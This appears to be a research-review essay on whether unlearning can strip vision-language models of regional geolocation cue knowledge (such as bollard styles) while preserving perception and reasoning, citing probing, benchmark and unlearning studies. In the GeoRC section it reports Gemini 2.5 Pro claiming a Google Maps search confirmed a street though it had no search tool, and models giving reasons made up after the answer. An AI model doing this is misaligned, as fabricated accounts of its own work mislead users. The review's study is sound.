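# Removing Regional Visual Cue Knowledge from Vision-Language Models: Can Knowledge Be Separated from Reasoning?

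## What would it mean to remove a model's knowledge of regional cues?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Many are good at geolocation, which means working out where a photo was taken using only what is visible in it. Part of this skill comes from regional cues, which are visible features, such as a road marking or a style of roof, that are more common in some regions than in others. Machine unlearning techniques change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It is an open question whether unlearning could remove what a vision-language model has learned about regional cues while leaving it able to understand a scene and reason about it.

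Experts at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of random Google Street View images, can place a photo using details that most people would not recognize as clues. For example, if a country road has a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, an expert can narrow the location to Austria and the countries of the former Yugoslavia. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026), a benchmark made from champion-level players' written explanations, uses this bollard to illustrate how a good explanation ties a feature to the regions that have it.

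Getting from the bollard to a place takes four steps:

1. Seeing: registering that there is a short post at the roadside, with an upright reflector and a black cap.
2. Linking: connecting posts of that design with Austria and the former Yugoslav countries.
3. Combining: setting that shortlist against what the other cues suggest, and narrowing it.
4. Naming: stating a place, with more or less confidence.

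Combining cues is easiest to follow in a person. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, worked through one photo. A white-walled house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like a eucalyptus forest suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he settled on Galicia. He recalled a fact for each observation, then used the facts to eliminate options, a method that would work just as well on facts about anything else.

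Models can get one step right and another wrong. In one case from Talreja and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a white roadside post with a tall orange reflector, called it the standard German design and answered Germany. The post was there, but the photo came from Czechia, so the error was in linking the post to a country. In another photo, an expert noticed yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge, a pattern used in Panama. The models didn't mention the stripes, which looks more like a failure to see them. The four steps describe the task, however, and most of the dispute is about whether the inside of a model divides up the same way.

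The proposed unlearning targets only linking. Afterwards, the model should still be able to describe the bollard, including its black cap, and explain what a reflector on a roadside post is for. Given the facts about which countries use which bollards, it should still be able to narrow down the country by elimination. It should also still name a town if the name is on a sign. But it should no longer connect the post to Austria on its own. Its guesses will get worse on photos where it relied on the bollard. This is the intended effect, not collateral loss, which is a drop in abilities that the unlearning was meant to leave alone.

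After unlearning a regional cue, the model should also be unsure what the cue indicates, rather than give a new answer. If it now assigns the black-capped post to Portugal, it has replaced the old association with a false one. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that this was a common side effect when they tried to make models forget profiles of people. One standard method reduced how often the target facts leaked into the model's reasoning from 50% to 21%, but raised the rate of unsupported substitutes from 36% to 57%.

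### The parts of a vision-language model

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector, often called a projector, converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. The language model then uses them and the user's question to write the answer. Everything the system has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

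Vision-language models differ in how they connect their vision and language parts. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worked with four models in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, including InstructBLIP, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen3.5. InstructBLIP's connector takes the question into account, so the visual information that reaches the language model depends on what the user asked. Llama 3.2 Vision adds an encoder and an adapter to an existing language model. Qwen3.5's developers fused text and images early on, which makes the boundary between the vision and language parts less distinct.

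There are reasons to doubt that seeing happens only in the encoder and the other three steps only in the language model. If the steps did divide this way, anyone wanting to remove the linking step could leave the encoder unchanged and know that the model's ability to see was intact.

### What unlearning asks for

An unlearning request consists of two sets of examples. The forget set defines what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep doing as before. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as a model close to one trained from scratch on the original data minus the forget set.

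That ideal fits a deletion request for one person's photos, but it fits bollards badly because a model presumably learns where a bollard is used from a great many street photos, captions and web pages. Nobody could list them all, let alone retrain the model without them. In practice, the forget set has to consist of examples that bring the knowledge out, such as photos of black-capped posts paired with questions about where such posts are found. The retain set should contain the same photos paired with different questions. *CUSE* (2026) makes the same distinction for people, saying that a model that has to forget who someone is should still describe their clothing, actions and surroundings.

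Removing a model's knowledge of regional cues takes more than getting it to stop answering. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) distinguishes blocking the answer to a particular query from breaking the associations through which other evidence leads back to the same person. In the weaker result, usually called suppression, the model stops giving the knowledge but its weights still hold it. For example, a model that refuses to say where a road is may still hint at the location by advising the driver to practice their German.

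Simply telling a model to forget achieves even less. In *Can VLMs Truly Forget?*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told 13 model configurations to forget certain objects, scenes, attributes, people and logos, and the models still recognised them about as well as before.

Li and colleagues aimed to stop their models from recalling a fact from an image while still letting them give the same fact in answer to a written question. That is sensible for a biography that is legitimately available elsewhere. With bollards, however, a model that reasons in writing could describe the post and then recall the fact from its own description. If the aim is to stop the inference, the removal has to work for the description as well as the photo.

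### Stored facts, or part of seeing and reasoning?

The case for trying to remove regional cue knowledge rests on the hypothesis that a model stores cue associations as facts, largely separate from its ability to see and reason, so they can be removed on their own. The rival view is that these associations are intertwined with perception and inference, so an edit strong enough to remove them also damages those abilities.

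The fact that people can write this knowledge down as a list supports the hypothesis that it can be separated from reasoning. In *G3*, Luo, Biamby and colleagues (2022) took 3,832 sentences from a GeoGuessr guidebook and supplied them to a system that had to assign Street View images to one of 90 countries. Its accuracy was 65.3% from images alone and 65.6% with unrelated news sentences added. With the guidebook, accuracy was 67.3%, a gain within the noise between runs, and it reached 69.7% when training also taught the system which sentences go with which country. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang and Deng (2026) likewise turn experts' reasoning into short written skills that guide a model without retraining it. So cue knowledge can be stored outside a model and still be useful. This doesn't show that a model that learned the cues from raw data stores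 them as a separable list, and Yang and Deng say that most existing methods rely on implicit memory in the weights.

Evidence from inside vision models is mixed. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a tool that breaks a vision model's internal activity into features that researchers can turn up or down one at a time. Turning down "sand" or "grass" left the rest of the scene in place, which suggests that narrow removal may be possible. But the same work found that CLIP, the basis of the vision encoder in some vision-language models, recognises country-specific visual patterns, from landmarks to sporting events. If the encoder's output already includes something like "looks Austrian", then the model partly links a cue to a region in the same step as seeing it, and there may be no separate fact about bollards to delete later in the model.

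James Hays, a researcher on *GeoRC*, suspects something similar. He told Georgia Tech that he thinks the models recognise Italy implicitly, for many reasons at once, and then look for evidence to support the guess. If he is right, removing the bollard fact might change the explanation but not the answer. That result would be awkward for both camps, because the removal would have broken nothing and the model would still make the unwanted inference.

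A more general reason for pessimism is that neural networks reuse their parts. Sarwar and colleagues say targeted removal is difficult because knowledge is spread over shared representations, so removing one association can disrupt unrelated behaviour. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* found that pruning the neurons that seemed most important to a person's profile barely changed what the model knew, which hints that the knowledge was spread across many neurons.

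The answer may depend on the cue. A black cap on a bollard is an arbitrary convention, so a model can connect it to Austria only by having learned that fact. But dry reddish soil and sparse grass suggest a climate found in only some parts of the world, so a model could partly infer the region from general knowledge that nobody wants to remove. The hypothesis is probably strongest for bollards and road lines and weakest for plants and landscapes.

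### Why it matters

A model that can work out where a photo was taken is useful for checking news footage, but it can endanger someone who has posted a picture of their street. Chen and colleagues contrast a public landmark, where a precise location is fine, with a private home, where it may reveal what the owner never meant to disclose. If cue associations can be removed on their own, a developer could stop a model from locating private homes while keeping its ability to describe the street, read the signs and answer questions about both. The model would lose some accuracy on harmless requests, since cues such as bollards also help to locate news footage.

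If they do not, this kind of protection will make the model less useful in general. Even a modest change can do a lot of damage. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP to give suitably vague locations, it scored 44% on a standard test of questions about images. The same model scored 75% when they left its weights alone and instead adjusted its internal activity as it answered. This result comes from one way of fine-tuning one older model, so it is weak evidence of what a careful removal would do.

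### Has anyone done it?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have removed regional cue knowledge from a vision-language model. The closest studies intervene at other steps, or at the linking step but for other subjects.

Some defences edit the photo before it reaches the model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, find the parts of a photo that give the location away and edit them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) does this too, and in one test masked houses, trees and plants as the main cues. These methods protect a photo only if someone treats it before sharing it. The paper on a separate system, also called *GeoCloak* (2026), lists the model-side protections as moderating the model's output and prompting it to refuse. Both act on what the model says about the location, as does the steering that Chen and colleagues propose, which changes how precisely the model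 states it. All of these methods leave the model's association between bollard and country unchanged.

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies unlearning to the vision encoder, so that the model discards the target's visual features. This would be the wrong approach for bollards, because the model should still be able to see them. *UPCORE* (2025) removes geographic facts from language models, under the topic "locations of certain places", such as which country Kyoto University is in, but it does not involve images.

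Two studies come closest to this kind of removal by cutting links between something visible and something else. Li and colleagues' own method reduced leakage of a person's profile from 50% to 7% with the target image, but only from 23% to 19% with a shuffled one, so most of the change was specific to the target image. They also report a moderate loss on material they wanted to keep, which they attribute to layers that serve many identities and relations at once. A type of bollard is a harder target than a person, because the model has to forget it in every photo and for several countries.

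*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a closer comparison. Its method weakens a model's tendency to report an object because the background is typical for it, while preserving recognition of the object itself. On three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of the answers went from right to wrong. But the associations it removed were causing mistakes, so removing them made the model more accurate. The link from a black-capped bollard to Austria is mostly correct, so a model gains no accuracy by losing it. According to the paper, the method may also work less well when object and background are highly entangled, as regional cues would be if the rival view is correct.

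## How much of photo geolocation is stored knowledge, and how much is reasoning?

Of the four steps from a bollard to a place, linking draws on stored knowledge and combining is reasoning. An unlearning method has a clear target if the model mostly links, going straight from something in the photo to a place. A model that mostly combines is harder to stop, because it might reach the same place from its remaining facts. James Hays suspects a third possibility, that the model recognises the whole scene at once and individual cues such as bollards contribute little.

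### How accurate are current models?

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested five models on 6,000 Flickr photos with precise location tags. The photos were spread across the continents and excluded images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had to locate each photo without its tag, web search or any other tool. Four of the models were from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the fifth was Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

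| Model | Median error | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic had no human scores on these photos, so it used results from 458 GeoGuessr duels for comparison. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in Master, the next division down, and 1,714 km in Gold. Both Mythos models beat all three, but the comparison is rough. The players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a single photo. The Flickr photos are more varied and presumably include a fair number of famous places.

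The models might also have seen these photos, along with their locations, in training. Anthropic repeated the test with photos from after the models' training cutoff and got a similar distribution of results. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about older models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 220 photos from their own collection and found a median error of only 0.7 km. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) compared Street View images from 2014, 2019 and 2024 and found that exposure in training had a fairly small effect. So the models aren't simply recalling the photo, but they may still be recalling the place from other photos of it, which is also stored knowledge.

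Anthropic thinks the jump from Opus 5 to the Mythos models came from better world knowledge and better vision. Its example is a photo of a pub called the Stags Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both mistook it for a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confused reasoning, answered Melbourne, Australia. Opus's reasoning did not correct its initial mistake about the pub. This is only one anecdote, though, and Anthropic reports no experiment that separates knowledge from vision, or either of them from reasoning.

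A pub's name differs from a regional cue because it identifies a single place. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within a kilometre of their true location. This may mean that knowing particular places and knowing what regions look like are partly separate abilities. Removing regional cues should mostly affect knowledge of what regions look like.

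A month later, Bellingcat, a group known for locating news footage, ran an independent test. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave a range of models 52 photos that had never appeared online, a set they deliberately made harder than those in their earlier rounds. They used two scores. The first, borrowed from GeoGuessr, rewards finding the right general area but barely changes when an error falls from 5 km to 500 metres. The second is logarithmic, so that same reduction improves the score as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

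Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. For the proposed unlearning, finding the general area matters more than finding the exact spot, because most regional cues can't narrow the location any further.

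### Do models' explanations match their answers?

An accurate answer shows little about how a model reached it. GeoRC, the benchmark of experts' explanations, gives better evidence of this by comparing the clues that people and models cite. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations, which they call reasoning chains, for 500 GeoGuessr scenes. Casapu and two other Champion-division players each explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical chain lists a few features and where each one occurs, then ends with a guess.

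To score a model's chain, a small language model acts as the judge. It takes each point in the model's chain and rates from 0 to 100 how closely anything in the expert's chain matches it. The average of these ratings is the precision, or how much of the model's evidence the expert also used. The judge then works in the other direction, from the expert's points to the model's, to get the recall, or how much of the expert's evidence the model found. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

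F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 credits a model for citing the same kind of evidence as the expert, not for naming the same country. Under the guidelines for the human graders, whose scores served to check the automatic judge, two points agree even if one chain links white outer road lines to Africa and the other links them to the Middle East. F1 therefore mostly measures whether a model picks out the features an expert would use. It measures much less well whether the model knows where those features are found, which is the knowledge the unlearning would target.

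Talreja and colleagues also scored two artificial baselines. For one, they gave a text-only model the country and city and had it write an explanation without the image. For the other, they used an expert's chain for a different scene.

| Source of the explanation | F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
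| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text model told the location, no image | 18.1 | – |
| Expert's chain for another scene | 1.9 | – |

The experts' score of 56.7 is a more realistic ceiling than 100, because nobody lists every cue and two good players may rely on different ones. GPT-5 scores 14 points lower than the experts, though it names almost as many countries correctly as the weakest of the three.

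Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for nearly two-thirds of the scenes, but its explanations scored only about four points higher than those of the text model, which knew the answer but never saw the image. Its precision was slightly worse than the text model's, at 26.8 against 27.9. Qwen3-VL-8B was clearly getting the location from the image, but most of the evidence it gave was no better than what another model could make up from knowing the answer.

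This fits what Hays suspects, that a model settles on the place first and comes up with the reasons afterwards. In the low-scoring chains that Talreja and colleagues read, the model stated a conclusion immediately and then justified it. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered Ukraine and added that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact street, although it had no search tool. In a small side experiment, they gave Google's Gemma 3 the same photo at full size and shrunk to 256 pixels square. Its guess changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine, but it cited the power lines as evidence both times.

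The larger models' scores also fit this account. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost identical F1 scores, but Gemini named the right country 13 percentage points more often. The evidence Gemini cites doesn't explain why it is better at finding the country.

The gap between models and experts could also arise because models miss small visual details. Experts often rely on details that take up very few pixels, such as faint road-edge dashes that are long in Norway and short in Sweden, and a model may lose these when it shrinks or compresses the image. This would lower its F1 even if the model didn't come up with its reasoning after answering. But a model that can't see the dashes but still answers Norway must be using something larger in the scene, so a model could both miss small details and recognise places as a whole.

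A model may also use a cue without mentioning it. Every model got the same prompt, and small models may lack the skill to write a good GeoGuessr explanation. People also leave out cues they use, and Talreja and colleagues suggest that future work try to record the tacit knowledge behind the experts' guesses.

The judge's score for a single chain differed from a human grader's by about 12 points on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.69. The errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so averages over 800 chains are much more reliable than individual scores. The 14-point gap between GPT-5 and the experts is probably reliable. The four-point gap between Qwen3-VL-8B and the text model is less reliable, because a slight bias towards one style of writing could shrink or widen it.

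### Does more reasoning help?

A more direct approach is to vary how much a model reasons before it answers. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with two tasks. In the first, the model sees a panorama and picks one of four countries, usually neighbours. The researchers filtered out easy images, such as those with national flags. In the second, the model has to find a street, town or set of coordinates, mostly from more detailed images.

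On the country task, raising OpenAI's o3 from medium to high reasoning effort improved accuracy by only 1.3%. Higher effort lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 1.5% with web search and 2.5% without it. Web search itself lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average. Qian and colleagues describe the country task as centred on recognition.

Reasoning helped more on the street task. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the scores of three OpenAI models by an average of 14.0% on images from the Chinese video site Bilibili and 5.9% on images from YouTube. Raising it from medium to high added nothing. Web search also helped, by about 6.5%, as expected when an image contains a shop name to look up.

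Qian and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning used clues that human annotators had verified. A model was only somewhat more likely to answer a question correctly when it used more of the important clues, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.39 depending on the model. GPT-5 had the lowest correlation, but that figure means little because GPT-5 shows users only a summary of its reasoning.

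These results are limited because the country task compares only medium and high effort, and a model might do all the useful reasoning at medium.

In *NAVIG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing guesses made with and without reasoning. Their system writes an analysis of the photo, looks up details in a GeoGuessr guidebook and an online map, and then guesses the location. They trained the analysis step on about 1,000 explanations drawn from expert players' YouTube commentary. They counted a guess within 750 km of the true location as correct at country level.

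The results depended on the model. Qwen2-VL scored 66.7% when it simply guessed. With the full system but no training on expert explanations, its score dropped to 60.9%. Adding the training raised it to 66.9%, almost the same as guessing. LLaVA, a weaker model, fell from 23.1% to 13.6% without the training and rose to 39.4% with it. A third model, MiniCPM-V, benefited from the system even without the training.

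For Qwen2-VL, the full procedure added 0.2 points to a plain guess. LLaVA gained a lot, more likely because training helped it use knowledge it had already stored than because it learned many new facts. A thousand explanations can't cover much of the world's roads and vegetation.

Removing the guidebook and map changed country accuracy by less than half a point for all three models. The system looked up only road signs, building signs and houses, so this result doesn't show that the models had already learned everything in the guidebook. For example, it didn't test their knowledge of bollards.

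### Which cues carry the weight?

Human experts rely heavily on man-made objects. In GeoRC they cite infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture, and they cite local culture least. Zhang and colleagues counted nouns in their five players' commentary and found fifteen core clues. Prominent ones include roads, cars, poles, and the languages on number plates, signs and houses. They also gathered 6,227 pairs of images and clues from players' guidebooks (for example, British chevron signs are black with white arrows). The number of pairs gives a rough idea of how many separate associations a thorough removal would have to cover.

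Models list similar cues when they explain their answers. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li and colleagues counted the words in o3's explanations, and "sign", "street", "road" and "lane" were among the most common. Vegetation, climate and terrain came up less often. But if models often make up their reasons afterwards, these explanations are weak evidence of which cues they used. Changing the photo and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test.

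Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, trained an image classifier to distinguish photos of France, India and Japan with 87% accuracy. They used a standard tool to find the parts of each photo that most influenced the classifier's answer, and cut these into object-like pieces, including vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings. Covering these pieces reduced accuracy more than covering random patches of similar size. The classifier was also more accurate when shown only the pieces than when shown only random patches.

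So at least some geolocation models depend on distinct, nameable objects, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove associations one at a time. But this was a small classifier choosing among only three countries that look very different. It could succeed with a few crude associations that would be useless for telling Austria from Slovenia.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found less clear-cut results for CLIP in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* They trained CLIP's image encoder to distinguish eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, then erased one type of cue at a time from the images and filled the gap with the surrounding colours. With one training method, erasing vegetation changed 7.9% of the predictions, erasing the sky changed 5.7%, and erasing vehicles or text changed under 2% each. Cutting the images into small blocks and shuffling them changed 43% to 46% of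 the trained encoders' predictions, depending on the training method.

No single type of cue was decisive in Los Angeles, and the arrangement of the scene mattered a great deal. This is roughly what one would expect if the model recognised the scene as a whole, but the evidence is limited. Vegetation and sky cover more of a photo than text does, and shuffling the blocks also ruined CLIP's ability to recognise ordinary objects. More than half of the test photos came from the same coordinates as a training photo, so the encoder could have memorised some spots. Neighbourhoods of one city also share their road markings, so cues that separate countries are of little use for telling them apart.

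Visible text seems to matter more when photos can come from anywhere in the world. On street photos from 123 countries, Li and colleagues report that o3 found the right city 46.6% of the time with text and 24.0% without it, while the median error rose from 3.7 km to 187 km. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 48.8% to 21.0%. They call this a masking experiment, but they also describe it as comparing images with and without text. Each model's overall accuracy lies between its two figures, as it would if these were two groups of photos rather than the same photos before and after masking. If so, some of the drop may come from the photos without text being harder in other ways, for instance because more of them are rural.

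Regional cues can bring a model close to the right location even when a photo has no readable text. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the photo shows a wooded footpath in Echternach, Luxembourg. o3 cited ivy, a pastel stucco house and a green handrail, and answered Cochem in Germany, about 70 km away.

Cues can also substitute for one another. Xu and colleagues noticed that when they blocked one strong cue, a model could still give the same location by using the others. So if removing a cue doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still have been using that cue.

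### Cues that come from Street View

Some of the most reliable cues in GeoGuessr are unrelated to the place itself. Google's camera car is sometimes visible in the image, and in some countries it looks distinctive. trausi's practice map for players, *A Learnable Meta World*, lists 19 of these cars. For example, the one in the Dominican Republic has a white front and a roof rack full of thick black rubber stripes. The GeoRC experts used such cues often enough that Talreja and colleagues gave them their own category, which also includes camera quality and knowledge of which roads Google has covered.

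Models can learn these cues too. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to identify the generation of the Google car, spot a snorkel on it, and consider which roads in a region have Street View coverage.

This is pure lookup, since nobody could work out from geography which car Google drove in Santo Domingo. It also makes any test that uses Street View harder to interpret. A model might forget Dominican road lines and still answer correctly because it recognises the roof rack, and the unlearning would look like a failure. Forgetting the roof rack would lower the model's score in the game without protecting anyone who posts a photo from their phone. The models also did well on Flickr photos and private collections, which don't have this problem, so the camera car can't be the main source of their ability.

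### How much of it looks like lookup?

Identifying the country in a photo relies mostly on stored knowledge. In the one experiment that varied reasoning effort, extra effort changed country accuracy by no more than a few percent in either direction, and Qwen2-VL did as well with a plain guess as with an elaborate analysis. Reasoning matters more for finding a street, where a model has to combine small details and follow up names. The experiments here don't support an exact split, because none of them disabled one ability and measured what the other could do alone.

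The form of the models' stored knowledge is much less clear. They might store thousands of separate facts, like the entries in a guidebook, or a general representation of what Austria looks like that was never made of separate facts. Durrieu and colleagues' results favour the first and Lee and colleagues' favour the second, but neither group tested a full vision-language model.

Some of what looks like lookup may also be reasoning that is never written down. A neural network can weigh dozens of cues against each other before it produces its first word. None of these experiments could distinguish this from directly recognising a place, because in both cases extra written reasoning wouldn't help and the explanation would come after the answer. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activity.

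## Where in the model are cue associations held?

It would help to know which part of the model links a black-capped bollard to Austria before trying to remove that link. There are three main possibilities, and unlearning should have a different result under each.

- The vision encoder makes the link. Its output for an Austrian road already contains something like "Central Europe", and the language model only puts this into words. Unlearning in the language model would change what the model says but leave the location in the vectors. A real removal would have to change the encoder, which the model also needs for seeing the bollard.
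- The language model makes the link. The encoder passes on a short post with a black cap, and the language model holds a fact like one in a guidebook, that such posts stand in Austria. Unlearning could leave the encoder alone, so perception would be safe. Removing the fact with written questions should also remove it for photos.
- Both parts contribute, so changing only one of them weakens the link without breaking it.

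### Reading a location from the encoder

Linear probing is a common way to check what information a layer contains. Researchers freeze the model, show it photos and record the vector *h* that the layer produces for each. They then fit a grid of weights *W* so that *W* × *h* comes as close as possible to each photo's latitude and longitude, and test it on other photos. The probe can only multiply and add, so it can't do much geographic inference on its own. If its predictions on the other photos are accurate, *h* already contained the location in a simple form.

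The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error / the squared error from always guessing the average location)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average location scores 0.

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, probed 18 models not trained specifically for geolocation. Eight were vision-only, and the other ten had also learned from text. These included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and full vision-language models such as LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma. The photos came from a landmark collection and from Flickr, with the Flickr photos sorted into 40 groups by content.

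| Model | Learned from text? | Average R² | Streets | Poles and columns | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| CLIP-large | Yes | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-12B (base) | Yes | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | No | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2-giant | No | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
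| ViT-large | No | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Models trained with text generally scored higher, even when the images were the same. MetaCLIP-huge and Web-SSL DINO-7B were trained on the same image collection, but only MetaCLIP used the captions. It scored 0.73 on landmarks, compared with 0.56 for DINO, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. Presumably captions often mention places, which helps an encoder learn what those places look like.

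LLaVA has a CLIP encoder and scored only slightly higher than CLIP itself, so most of the location information a probe can read in LLaVA seems to be there before its language model processes the image. This supports the idea that the encoder already sorts images by region.

The sorting is coarse, though. The CLIP-large probe's median error on landmarks was about 1,090 km, enough to tell Austria from Japan but not from Slovenia. The probe also uses the whole photo. It did well on street scenes and badly on close-ups of objects, and the results don't show that a bollard contributes to its location estimate.

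The layer-by-layer results suggest that the language model matters too. Location generally became easier to read with depth in the vision-only models, but in the vision-language models it was easiest to read in the early layers of the language model. When the photo came without a question, the signal levelled off after those layers, and in Gemma it faded until the probe did worse than guessing the average.

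When Locatelli and colleagues asked the models for coordinates, the signal lasted much longer. In LLaVA it grew through the language model's layers, and in Qwen it reached 0.88 on landmarks, up from about 0.75. A string of random words did not have this effect. So the language model probably adds its own knowledge when the question requires it, at least for famous places.

### Why readable information may go unused

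A successful probe shows that a researcher can read the location from a layer, but the model may never use that information. For example, the encoder might separate Austrian roads from Spanish ones as a by-product of recording soil and roof shapes, while the language model does not use that difference and relies on the bollard.

Models do ignore information in this way. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering an image barely affected Qwen3-VL's answer. In each of six models, a probe on the encoder could tell altered images from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, which was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model's answer changed. The researchers chose cases in which Qwen3-VL was already ignoring the alteration, so the result shows that models can ignore information their encoders hold, but not how often they do.

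Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found the same pattern later in the network, inside the language model. A probe could read the evidence for the right answer from the middle layers, but swapping the activations there had little effect on the output. Only swaps in the late layers changed the answer. An unlearning method that erased location information from the layers where a probe reads it best might therefore have very little effect on the model's answers.

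Locatelli and colleagues tested whether Qwen uses the location information their probe found. They replaced the numbers in one layer that mattered most to the probe with the numbers for a landmark in another country. In one case this worked, and Qwen placed the Egyptian Step Pyramid in Rome. But across 208 pairs of landmarks, only 11% of outputs at the best setting kept the landmark's name and gave the new location, compared with 6% when they swapped the same share of numbers at random. At the best setting, 78% of outputs gave the new location but only 12% kept the original name, so changing the location usually changed the landmark as well.

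That result is discouraging for narrow removal, but the test was harsh. A landmark's identity is more closely tied to its location than a bollard is to a country, and the scoring counted even a small typo in a name as a failure.

Causal tracing tests directly which activity a model depends on. Researchers corrupt the input so that the answer changes, then restore the original activity at one point in the network and measure how much of the original answer comes back. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) applied this method to vision encoders, which process an image as a grid of small patches. In CLIP, a patch's influence had almost no correlation (0.062) with how much it overlapped the object in question, and the larger models tested gave similar results.

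Their measure exaggerates the mismatch, because a small patch entirely inside a large object still gets a low overlap score. But some of the most influential patches didn't touch the object at all. A bollard's effect on the answer may therefore travel through vectors that correspond to the road or the sky, and a search limited to the bollard's patches would miss it.

### Facts in the language model

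Research on how models recall facts about things they see gives some support to the idea that the language model holds the link. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, asked models about famous people, landmarks, paintings and logos, using only those that each model could name from a photo. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly when given the subject's name, but only 28% when given the photo. The model often failed to connect a subject it recognised with a fact it knew, so recognising and recalling are at least partly separate steps.

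Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. A language model looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but the LLaVA models they examined identify a pictured thing only in the middle or late layers, after the lookup normally happens. When they copied the early lookup results from the original language model into LLaVA, they recovered 35% of the missing answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions.

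Eleven of the 14 models tested recalled facts less well from images than from text, but the loss varied widely. Gemma 3 showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only two points. These two models identify the subject early enough to use the same pathway for images as for text. In models like these, the same stored fact could be used to answer both written questions and questions about photos, so the language model is a reasonable place to attempt removal.

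Letting Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason in writing also raised its accuracy on images, from 28% to 43%, presumably because once it has named the subject, it can answer from the word instead of the picture.

However, all of this research concerns things with names. Most people have no name for a style of bollard, and most captions probably don't include one, so the model may have to link a shape to a country without an intermediate name like "Perito Moreno Glacier". These experiments don't show whether it uses the same pathway to do so.

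### Does forgetting in text carry over to images?

If the language model stores a single copy of a fact and uses it for both text and images, unlearning the fact in text should also remove it for images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark called UNLINK-VL to test this. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, organisations and other entities that the models could recognise from either a name or a photo. They gathered facts about each one from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote every question in two forms. For example, one form asks where Taylor Swift was born, while the other shows her photo and asks where the person in the image was born.

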